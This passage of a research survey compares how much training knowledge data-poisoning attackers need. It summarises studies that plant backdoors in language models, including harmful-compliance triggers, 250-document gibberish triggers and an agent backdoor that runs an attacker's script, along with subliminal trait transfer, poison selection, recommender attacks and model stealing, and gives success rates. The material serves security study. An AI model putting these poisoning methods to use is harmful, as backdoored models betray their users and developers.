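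Training has several stages, and an outsider knows different things about each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

| Stage | What an outsider may have | What often stays private |
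|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | public collections of web text, such as FineWeb; published architectures and recipes | the mixture of sources, the filters, the order of the data |
| Instruction tuning | the starting weights, if the base model is public; public data sets, such as Alpaca; common fine-tuning code | purchased or in-house examples, hyperparameters, the chat template |
| Preference tuning | public data sets, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF | the weights that enter this stage, which depend on the private instruction data |

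The chat template is the set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, roughly takes the place of the feature set X in the notation (D, X, f, w).

The public parts are enough to build a complete system. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a command-line agent from scratch using a published architecture, FineWeb, open-source training code and the general structure of a published recipe. Companies that sell access to closed models reveal much less. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI gives no details of the training procedure behind its fine-tuning service.

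Researchers often assume that attackers know more than this. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the poison on it in advance. This helps even an attacker who computes no gradients, because they can discard poison that fails the test.

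### When later training removes the poison

A trial run of an attack can mislead an attacker who knows about only one stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) instruction-tuned four open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned some of these refusal examples by adding a fixed phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase.

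Clean preference tuning then reduced this rate almost to zero with both methods tested, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO trains the model directly on the pairs of answers. PPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here to raise the scores the model's answers get from a separate reward model trained on the pairs.

The backdoor was easy to restore. On the smallest model, an attacker who poisoned only the DPO data needed to poison 2% of the pairs to reach 100% success. If the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, poisoning 1% of the pairs or less was enough for nearly 100% success. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had little effect by itself, but it worked if the instruction stage had also been poisoned.

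Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker should split a fixed budget between the stages. They compare poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs with poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. The result is more striking because the two data sets differ so much in size. 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples, while 0.5% of the preference pairs is about 200 if they used the whole public set.

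Clean training can also strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors, planted by poisoning less than 1% of the instruction data, that almost never acted at first but became stronger during clean reinforcement learning. An attacker who tested such a poison right after instruction tuning would wrongly give up on it, much as StingRay's attacker abandoned poison that would have fooled the malware detector.

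### Shared starting weights

When the victim fine-tunes a public model, the attacker can start from the same weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can matter even if the training data look meaningless. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues, who largely follow the same design, describe it in four steps:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
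2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

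In a poisoning attack, the teacher would be a surrogate that generates the poisoned data itself, and the attacker wouldn't need to see its weights. Cloud and colleagues could not inspect the OpenAI models or their fine-tuning procedure, but their teachers and students still had the same starting point.

### Why one small step transfers the trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. In a simplified version, the teacher and student share starting weights θ₀, and g is the gradient of a "trait loss" that is low for a model that loves cats. The teacher takes one small step towards the trait and reaches θ₀ − εg. The student then trains on an unrelated input to match the teacher's output, with squared error as its loss.

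Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, at θ₀. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about −εJg. One training step with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by

Δθ ≈ −ηε JᵀJg

and its trait loss by

g · Δθ ≈ −ηε ‖Jg‖²

To this approximation, the student's trait loss cannot rise, because a square cannot be negative. The loss falls unless Jg is zero, which would mean that the teacher's new trait had not affected the output.

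Suppose the model has two weights and one output, with g = (3, 4), J = (1, 0) and ε = η = 0.1. The teacher's step lowers its trait loss by about 2.5. The student's step lowers its trait loss by 0.09, although the student was trained on nothing about cats.

If the student has different starting weights, it has its own J and its own g. Even if both models gave the same output at first, the change would be

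−ηε (J_S g_S) · (J_T g_T)

where S stands for student and T for teacher. This product can have either sign. If J_T g_T is 3 and J_S g_S is −2, the student's trait loss rises by 0.06. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the one-step case in a similar way and points out that the shared start makes the two models' derivatives identical.

The argument resembles gradient matching, because the student's training gradient lines up with the gradient the attacker wants. Here the alignment comes from the shared starting weights, so nobody has to optimise the text. The argument also has the same gap as gradient matching, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem holds close to the shared starting weights and does not guarantee alignment throughout a long training run. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that,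 in an experiment with small networks and handwritten digits, the alignment lasted and contributed to the transfer.

### Different starting weights

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student must share the teacher's initial weights, because only a student with the same internal structure can recover the teacher's preference from the numbers it generates. Later experiments contradict this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose pretraining differed in known ways. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and trained control students on numbers from models without the preference.

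The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. The last column gives those students' median gain over their matched controls, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
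| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains more successes than chance would explain, so none of the shared properties is necessary for success. But the gain is much larger when the model is the same. In Pythia, the median gain drops from 35.3 points to less than one when nothing is shared. This understates the difference, because the median excludes students that failed.

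"Initial weights" means a model's random weights before pretraining, and "same model" means identical weights after pretraining. Someone who poisons the fine-tuning of a public model is in the "same model" row. Knowing only the initial weights helped much less, and in OLMo it gave no measurable benefit. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often took so much training that the students got worse at ordinary text.

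Part of the signal was in how often the teacher began a list with each number. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies and used them to build new lists of randomly drawn numbers. The new lists kept 40–92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models but only 5–36% between identical OLMo models, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, seems to matter more in OLMo.

### Settings that can matter as much as the weights

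An attacker with the right base model may still lack the fine-tuning settings. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how complicated the addition can be. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B was weak at very low and very high ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Subliminal learning disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

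The system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation, mattered even more. At rank 32, a student trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. When tested without a system prompt, the same student named wolves 12.9% of the time. At rank 8, a student trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with that prompt, and 0.9% of the time when tested with Qwen's.

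Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA. That claim is too general, because Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning. They also obtained it with plain SGD, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needed. Clarke and colleagues' German-language trigger and Thrush and colleagues' QR code had both failed with SGD, so it is still unclear which failures are due to the optimiser itself and which to a poorly chosen learning rate.

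### Choosing which preferences to poison

Random poisoning requires no knowledge of the model, so it is a natural baseline for measuring how much such knowledge helps an attacker. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for DPO on three older models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The training data were 42,537 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. The attacker poisoned a pair by adding a trigger to the prompt and swapping the labels, so that the more harmful answer was marked as better.

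The informed attacker first trained a model π on the clean pairs, starting from a reference model π_ref. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, the attacker then computed

s = β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)]

where β controls how closely DPO keeps the model to its reference. A high score means that clean training strongly taught the model to prefer y₊. The attacker poisoned the pairs with the highest scores.

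This may work because the DPO gradient weights each pair by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the model's error on the pair. For a pair with swapped labels and score s, this weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.5 at s = 0 and 0.95 at s = 3. A swapped pair with a high score therefore keeps a large weight during training, and its gradient opposes what the model learns from the clean data.

The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the answers that the poisoned Llama 2 model gave after five epochs of training when the trigger was present.

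| Share of pairs poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By poisoning 0.5% of the pairs (about 212), the informed attacker did as well as random poisoning did with eight times as many (4%). The results are noisy, though, since random poisoning appears to do less harm at 5% than at 4%. On a second measure, based on a reward model, selected poison at 0.5% had somewhat less effect than random poison at 4% (2.46 against 3.02). At 0.1%, selection made no clear difference on either measure.

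More detailed knowledge did not improve the attack further. Pathmanathan and colleagues also ranked pairs by how far their gradients pointed in the average direction. This worked better than random choice but not as well as the simple score. When they used gradients to pick the best tenth of a larger score-selected set for Mistral, the reward-based measure fell from 1.62 to 0.55. An average gradient reflects what the model learns from clean data, and there is no obvious reason why it should identify the best poison.

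This attacker had a cleanly trained copy of the victim. To see whether another model could replace that copy, Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the top-scoring pairs across models. Llama 2 shared almost none with Mistral or Gemma, but Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, 44 times the overlap expected by chance. Overlap measures transfer only indirectly, though, because a pair just outside the victim's top 0.5% may be nearly as harmful as one inside it.

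The advantage of selection may also be smaller in other systems. Sanderson and colleagues chose which preference pairs to poison at random, and needed to poison 2% of them for complete success with DPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The models and measures differ too much between the studies to say how much selection would have reduced that figure.

### Scores that carry over to other models

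Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, use model scores in another way, without changing any text or label. They take an ordinary set of preference pairs and a system prompt such as "respond in Spanish". For each answer, they measure how much more likely the system prompt makes it:

Δ(x, y) = log P(y | prompt x, with the system prompt) − log P(y | prompt x)

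Attackers subtract the rejected answer's value from the preferred answer's and keep the pairs with the largest differences. A student model trained on these pairs starts to answer in Spanish, although the original data contain no Spanish.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by approximating the log-probability of an answer as a dot product between one vector for the prompt and answer and another for the system prompt. Most pairs have nothing to do with Spanish, but their vectors still point very slightly towards or away from it. If 10,000 pairs each push the model by 0.01 in the same direction, the total is 100, whereas pushes with random signs would mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 1.

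They report that the effect transfers between model families, which fits the explanation if different models arrange text in similar ways. The attacker then needs only some language model to compute the scores. However, the attacker must be able to choose which pairs make up the data set, and few poisoners have that much control.

A larger collection of data sets supports the same conclusion. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for fine-tuning sets of about 150 examples that look ordinary but cause an unexpected behaviour, so that researchers can learn to predict such effects. One of their four search methods builds on the metagradient method of Thrush and colleagues, and another is the scoring method above. They tested every candidate on one model with 1.7 billion parameters and found 6,575 data sets for eight behaviours.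 Many of these also worked on models from other families and of other sizes. The search methods received different amounts of computation, so the results don't show whether the gradient method finds better data than the scoring method. As in Aden-Ali and colleagues' experiments, the student trained only on the selected examples.

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, adapted gradient matching to text. Their attacker wants the model to memorise and reveal a secret in somebody else's training records, and knows the format of the records but not the secret. The attack optimises continuous stand-ins for a few tokens, then replaces each with the nearest real token. The surrogate has the victim's architecture but not its weights. The attack extracted 86% of the secrets from language models, compared with up to 100% for an attacker who could also change the training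 loss. Lacking control of the training therefore lowered the success rate relatively little. However, these success rates do not measure how much the gradients added over simpler decoy records.

### About 250 documents

Knowing how a model is trained is less useful to an attacker if poisoning without that knowledge already takes little effort. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, generally on about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each contained the start of an ordinary document, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including some on half or double the data, with three seeds for each configuration.

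With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size. Its effect was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already meant the text was noticeably broken. The attack did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

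Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training procedure they could not see.

One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to counteract what the model learns from the poison. The combined effect of the poisoned documents then depends on their number, regardless of how much other data there is. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution. The rule does not hold for the attack by Draganov and colleagues, which transfers between different models and depended on the share of poisoned examples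 rather than their number.

The 250 documents were not tailored to a particular model. Knowing more about the model might let an attacker use fewer documents, but someone who can publish 50 web pages can probably publish 250. Knowing the order of the data would not have helped much either. In the Pythia experiments, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, the distribution of poisoned examples across batches had little effect on success, except that each example was less effective when a batch contained many of them.

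An attacker's knowledge is more likely to matter for what happens after the poisoning. Continued clean pretraining gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been distributed, but three test cases were too few to explain this dependence. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic instruction and preference tuning, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison.

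### A harder goal

Hu and colleagues studied both of these open questions. Their attacker wants a command-line agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever a trigger appears. The poison enters during pretraining and must survive clean instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The attacker knows nothing about the architecture, tokenizer, data mixture, training settings or chat template.

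They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, at most 0.1% of them poisoned, and compared two kinds of poisoned document. *Demonstrations* are imitation conversations in which an agent responds to the trigger with the harmful command. *Declarations* are ordinary-looking technical texts that state the connection between trigger and command as fact. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or any file path containing the name of a particular AI company.

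The table shows results for declarations at 0.1% poison after all training stages. Each figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the figures look high. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8% per attempt would produce 93% over 32 attempts. However, an agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker may need only one success.

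Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus took about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, compared with 20.0% at the full rate in the matching run. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents, but theirs were much longer, so the two attacks used similar amounts of text, roughly 420,000 tokens for Souly and colleagues and 500,000 for Hu and colleagues. An amount of blind poison that reliably produced gibberish therefore hardly ever produced the command. The low-rate test used a single seed and the weaker trigger, so the file path trigger might have done better.

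Knowledge could help more here than in the gibberish attack, and knowing the victim's chat template seems most likely to help. Hu and colleagues wrote their demonstrations in 32 public templates and deliberately left out the victim's. At 4 billion parameters, the demonstrations succeeded for 3.2% of prompts with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. Demonstrations in the victim's template might have done much better, but the experiment did not include any. The declarations don't imitate a conversation, so the attacker had no template to guess.

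## Costs compared with black-box poisoning

Hu and colleagues' attacker needed almost no knowledge of the victim but did need about 500,000 documents. An attacker who knows more may need less poison, but must first obtain that knowledge and then use it to compute the poison. A comparison of grey-box and black-box attacks therefore has to include how much information and computation attackers need, and how many poisoned examples they place or observations of the victim they make.

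### Poisoning without feedback

Label flipping and planting a backdoor with a fixed trigger are black-box methods that need no surrogate model. Both take almost no computation, but the attacker usually has to control the labels.

How far knowledge could reduce the number of poisoned examples this attacker needs depends on the goal. For indiscriminate harm, optimisation can make each example much more damaging, as it did against Muñoz-González and colleagues' linear digit classifier. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model learned a large fixed patch as a trigger from three images in 50,000, and an attacker who can submit three images gains very little from a method that needs only two. Optimisation would be of similarly little use for planting a gibberish trigger in language models, which took 250 documents.

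A black-box attacker can also make poison on a guessed model. Guo and Liu (2020), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with BlackCard, a clean-label attack that requires only the victim's task and its list of labels. The target t is a picture of a plain black card, which belongs to none of the victim's classes. The attacker wants the victim to classify it like some base image b, say a dog:

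1. The attacker downloads a public model for a similar task and trains a copy of it to call the card a dog.
2. Starting from b, the attacker adjusts the pixels to find an image x that minimises

‖x − b‖² + α[(p(x) − 1)² − ‖φ(x) − φ(b)‖² + ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖²]

Here p(x) is the probability of "dog" according to the retrained copy, φ gives the original public model's features, and α sets the balance. The first and last terms alone would be feature collision. The other two make the copy confident that x is a dog while moving the features of x away from those of real dogs, so the confidence has to come from features of the card.

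A single poisoned image worked 98–100% of the time on five data sets of digits, clothing, traffic signs and faces, but only 10.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. With 3 to 14 poisoned images, depending on the data set, the victim model mislabeled the card with full confidence.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary targets. Guo and Liu tried to get the card classified as each class in turn. A clean CIFAR-10 network has to give the card one of ten labels, so about one attempt in ten would succeed without any poison, and 10.4% is hardly better. The clean training data also contain nothing like the card, so they do little to counteract the poison. With real CIFAR-10 photographs as targets, feature collision almost never worked against networks trained from scratch.

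BlackCard also works better when the attacker knows roughly how accurate the victim model is. On MNIST, a victim with 83.24% accuracy had only 6.43% confidence in the wrong label when the poison was made on a model with 98.21% accuracy. When the two models were swapped, confidence was 100%. Guo and Liu consider this a mild requirement, since victims tend to use the best model available and the attacker can choose a less accurate one.

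An attack that relies on a guessed model can do worse than one that uses no model. Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, studied an attacker who has the victim's training set and can only delete examples from it. The attacker removes 20 of 400 images of two digits to make a small network misread one chosen image. A genetic algorithm tries many sets of 20, checks each on a surrogate model and recombines the best. It succeeded every time when the surrogate matched the victim exactly, but 27% of the time when the surrogate had half as many neurons per layer. Deleting the 20 images closest to the target that did not have the attacker's desired label succeeded 45% of the time, without a surrogate or any training runs. Each figure comes from about 50 attempts, so the gap between 27% and 45% could partly be chance, but the mismatched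 surrogate clearly made the search much less effective. The search can also require many training runs, since the paper's greedy version, which tests every remaining image before each deletion, would train 7,810 models to choose 20 images.

### Watching the victim

An attacker without a good surrogate can experiment on the victim model by submitting poison, waiting for it to retrain, and adjusting the poison based on what changed. Recommender systems are the usual test case because almost anyone can open accounts and see the recommendations they get.

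*Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack called CopyAttack. The attacker tries to make a film recommender promote obscure films by copying the histories of real users from another film site. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose which history to copy next and how much of it to keep. After every three copies, the attacker checks the recommendations shown to 50 accounts opened in advance. The reward is the share of these accounts that were recommended the target film.

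Adding 30 copied profiles raised the share of users with the film in their top 20 from 3.8% to 26.0%. Thirty accounts is a small number for a site with 19,267 users, but the copied histories averaged 695 films each and together equalled nearly 5% of the site's viewing records. The evaluation also ranked each film against only 100 others, so a film placed at random would make the top 20 about a fifth of the time.

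Feedback from the victim model produced only part of the gain. Copying random users who had watched the film, and keeping 70% of each history, raised the share to 17.7% without feedback, so feedback accounted for a little over a third of the rise. On a second pair of sites, the share started at 4.6%. The best copying rule without feedback raised it to 10.2% and CopyAttack raised it to 27.0%, so feedback accounted for about three quarters of the rise.

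Using the full budget once takes ten checks of 50 accounts, or 500 lists of recommendations, and reinforcement learning has to repeat this many times. Fan and colleagues could do this quickly because their recommender's weights stayed fixed. It computes recommendations from the current viewing records, so new profiles affected them immediately. Their result therefore shows what an attacker can learn from feedback, but leaves out the slowest part of poisoning, which is waiting for the victim to retrain.

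In *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) say that retraining an online recommender once takes between a few hours and a few days. The attacker cannot start the retraining and does not know when it has happened, and the service limits how often the attacker can see results. If the recommender were retrained once a day, collecting 1,000 observations, one after each retraining, would take nearly three years.

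Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their attack, LOKI, on a local simulator made of several common recommenders. To avoid retraining even the simulator, they estimated each fake user's effect from the inverse Hessian, as in implicit differentiation. With fake users equal to 3% of the real ones and 15 actions per fake user, the display rate for the promoted products reached 5.5% against one recommender. On average, LOKI improved on the best simple rule more than eightfold. Zhang and colleagues call the attacker black-box, but it has every user's full activity history, so its knowledge is (D, X, f̂, ŵ). The simulator also appears to have included the victim's own algorithm. In effect, LOKI uses grey-box knowledge in place of observations that are hard to obtain.

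An attacker can also save observations by making them before the attack. The attacker in *AlignPoison* (2026) first queries the clean recommender to score which kinds of user history are worth imitating, then divides a fixed number of fake histories among them. The attacker does not have to wait for the system to be retrained after each adjustment, but has to predict the effect of retraining from the clean system's behaviour.

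Papers often report the success of attacks on recommenders as a multiple of the rate before the attack, which can make black-box attacks look more effective for a given number of fake users than they are. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that 5% fake users got random items recommended to about 5.5 times more people, although the attacker did not know the architecture. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), the same kind of attack with 1% fake users multiplied the hit ratio on a video data set by 33 in the white-box setting and by 4,000 in the black-box setting. The black-box victim used a different algorithm, which had recommended the items to far fewer people before the attack. A 4,000-fold rise from 0.0001% to 0.4% reaches fewer people than a 33-fold rise from 0.03% to 1%.

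### Why trial and error is expensive

An attacker who can only try poison and observe the result cannot compute the metagradient, and must estimate it by finite differences between trials. A thousand colour images of 32 × 32 pixels have 1,000 × 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072,000 adjustable values. The estimate requires one baseline training run plus one run per value, or 3,072,001 runs. At one minute per run, a single step of the attack takes nearly six years of computation.

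Computing a metagradient takes only a few times as much compute as one training run. In the earlier REPLAY example, the forward training takes about 2.7 times as many steps as an ordinary run, and the attacker then differentiates through the run once. If an ordinary backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the total is between four and five ordinary runs, or about five minutes instead of six years.

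Finite differences may also be unreliable if the trials run on the victim's system, because the victim's seed usually changes between runs and the resulting variation could easily hide the effect of changing one pixel value. A grey-box attacker can avoid this variation by fixing the seed on a surrogate.

Changing all the values at once in a random direction is cheaper. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, use an estimator of this kind. For a fixed seed and data sample, and in the notation used for poisoning, it is

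ĝ = (1/q) Σ d · [A(P + μuᵢ) − A(P)]/μ · uᵢ

where d is the number of adjustable values, each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1, μ is a small distance and q is the number of directions tried. If every value of A needs a training run, the estimate takes q + 1 runs, however large d is.

Suppose d is 2 and the true gradient is (3, 4). Trying only the direction (1, 0) gives the estimate (6, 0), whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.6. Trying (0, 1) gives (0, 8), and the average of the two estimates is the true gradient. With few directions and many values, the estimate misses most of the gradient. Liu and colleagues show that the part of its variance due to the random directions grows like d/q if μ is small enough.

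For small steps, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about

1/√(1 + d/q)

With 3,072,000 values and 100 directions, the cosine is 0.0057. By the alignment formula used earlier for surrogates, a step of fixed length would add about 0.6% as much harm as a step of the same length along the true gradient. Adding half as much harm as the true gradient would take about a million directions. The errors partly cancel over many steps, so the attack still makes progress, but slowly. In a transfer attack, the cosine depends on how similar the surrogate is to the victim, and a large number of pixels doesn't by itself make it small.

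*Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) seems to contradict this. It compared poison made with gradients and poison made from the victim model's outputs alone, at a poisoning rate of 15%, and found that both lowered accuracy by similar amounts. But methods like the one it used alternate small changes to the poison and to the weights, without a full training run between trials, and query the objective at weights the attacker chooses. An outsider cannot set the weights of another company's model, so the experiment doesn't show how many trials an attacker would need against a victim that retrains in private.

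Feedback-driven attacks narrow the options they search. CopyAttack considers only histories that contain the promoted film. When Fan and colleagues removed this restriction and stopped trimming the histories, the attack achieved nothing on the first pair of sites. CopyAttack also arranges the histories in a tree, so the attacker makes a few choices between branches instead of one among hundreds of thousands of users. Without the tree, the attack on the second pair of sites had produced no result after 48 hours, while the other versions took a few hours.

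A grey-box attack also takes computation, but the attacker runs it on their own machines. Zheng and Li's attack, for example, took 16 to 48 seconds per step for each surrogate model. The attacker can test poison privately, without accounts, and discard what doesn't work before anybody sees it.

### What the information costs

Some information about training is cheap to recover. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how to calculate the regularisation strength λ from a trained model. At the training optimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel:

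b + λa = 0

Here b is the gradient of the loss on the training data and a is the gradient of the penalty, both at the trained weights. An attacker who knows the data, the algorithm and the weights can compute a and b, which leaves λ as the only unknown. Each weight supplies one equation, usually far more than the attacker needs, so Wang and Gong use the least-squares solution

λ = −(a · b)/(a · a)

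In the ridge example, the ten clean points have |x| = 1 and y = x. Apart from a shared factor of 2, the gradient of the loss is 10w − 10 and that of the penalty is w. At the trained slope, 10w − 10 + λw = 0, so λ = 10/w − 10. The clean slope of 10/12 (about 0.833) gives λ = 2, the victim's true setting.

Wang and Gong tested the method on six data sets, with λ ranging from 0.001 to 1,000. The relative error was below 0.0001 for several types of regression. They also tested a defence in which the victim rounds the weights before releasing them. In the ridge example, rounding the slope to 0.8 would change the attacker's estimate of λ from 2 to 2.5, but this would move the best position for the poisoned point only from 6 to 6.06. For lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, the error stayed below about 0.001 even when they rounded the weights to one decimal place.

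The weights need not be public. Wang and Gong also used Amazon Machine Learning, which at the time disclosed neither weights nor hyperparameters. They had it train a logistic regression on part of their own data, recovered the weights from 200 queries at $0.0001 each, and solved for λ. They did this to save money on tuning, and the total bill fell from $1.02 to $0.16 with a 0.92% relative loss of accuracy.

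The two cents' worth of queries would be the easiest requirement for a poisoner to meet. The method also needs the training data, which Wang and Gong had because they supplied it. If an attacker in the ridge example used substitute data that followed y = 1.1x, the formula would give λ = 11/w − 10 = 3.2 instead of 2. The method assumes that training ended close to a minimum, and it does not recover the learning rate, the number of epochs or the seed. Wang and Gong leave architecture, dropout and batch size to future work.

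An attacker who knows how the victim tunes λ may not need to steal it, because repeating the tuning on a small sample from the same source could be enough. In one of Wang and Gong's tests, the λ chosen on 3% of the training data gave almost the same error as the λ chosen on all of it.

Outsiders have recovered much less from large commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited how a language model's last layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into scores for a much larger vocabulary. The scores for different prompts are therefore all combinations of a limited number of patterns, and counting the patterns gives the length of the internal list, known as the model's width. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to changes that leave the outputs the same.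 Finding the width of GPT-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder.

A model's width is a clue to its size, but a poisoner who knew it would still lack the training data, the hyperparameters and nearly all the weights. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) infers how a service uses the model's probabilities to choose words. Those settings apply after training, so they would not help an attacker simulate the training itself.

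What developers choose to publish makes a much bigger difference. As Carlini and colleagues note, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of its architecture, size, data set construction or training method, and Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. But EleutherAI published these details for Pythia. An attacker may therefore find all the information a grey-box attack needs in public documents for one model, and be unable to carry out the same attack on another.

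None of these studies measured all three costs for grey-box and black-box attacks on the same victim with the same goal. The attacks in the table have different goals, so they cannot be ranked by poison count.

| Attack | Information needed | Computation | Poisoned examples and observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | the task and its labels | almost none | 10 added to 1,000 digits raised error from 2% to 2.1%; no observations |
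| Fixed trigger | the task and its labels | almost none | 3 in 50,000 images for a large patch; no observations |
| BlackCard | the task, its labels, a rough idea of the victim's accuracy | retraining one public model; time not reported | 1 to 14 images for a card unlike any class; no observations |
| CopyAttack | user histories from a similar site | a few hours | 30 profiles and 500 recommendation lists per pass; not measured with retraining |
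| LOKI | all users' activity histories | training several recommenders; time not reported | fake users equal to 3% of real ones; observations replaced by a simulator |
| Gradient matching | the architecture, a trained surrogate, the target image | under 4 GPU-hours on ImageNet | 0.05% of images for 80% success; no observations |
| Metagradient descent | the training data and procedure, but not the seed; cost of obtaining private data not measured | roughly four to five training runs per step | 2.5% of images for a 14.4-point loss of accuracy; no observations |

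## Detectability, and defences that do not rely on secrecy

Most of the victims described so far trained on whatever the attacker submitted. A careful company checks its data before training, and a poisoned example does no damage if a filter removes it. The attacker then needs poison that is hard to detect as well as harmful, and knowing how the company looks for it may help.

### What defenders look for

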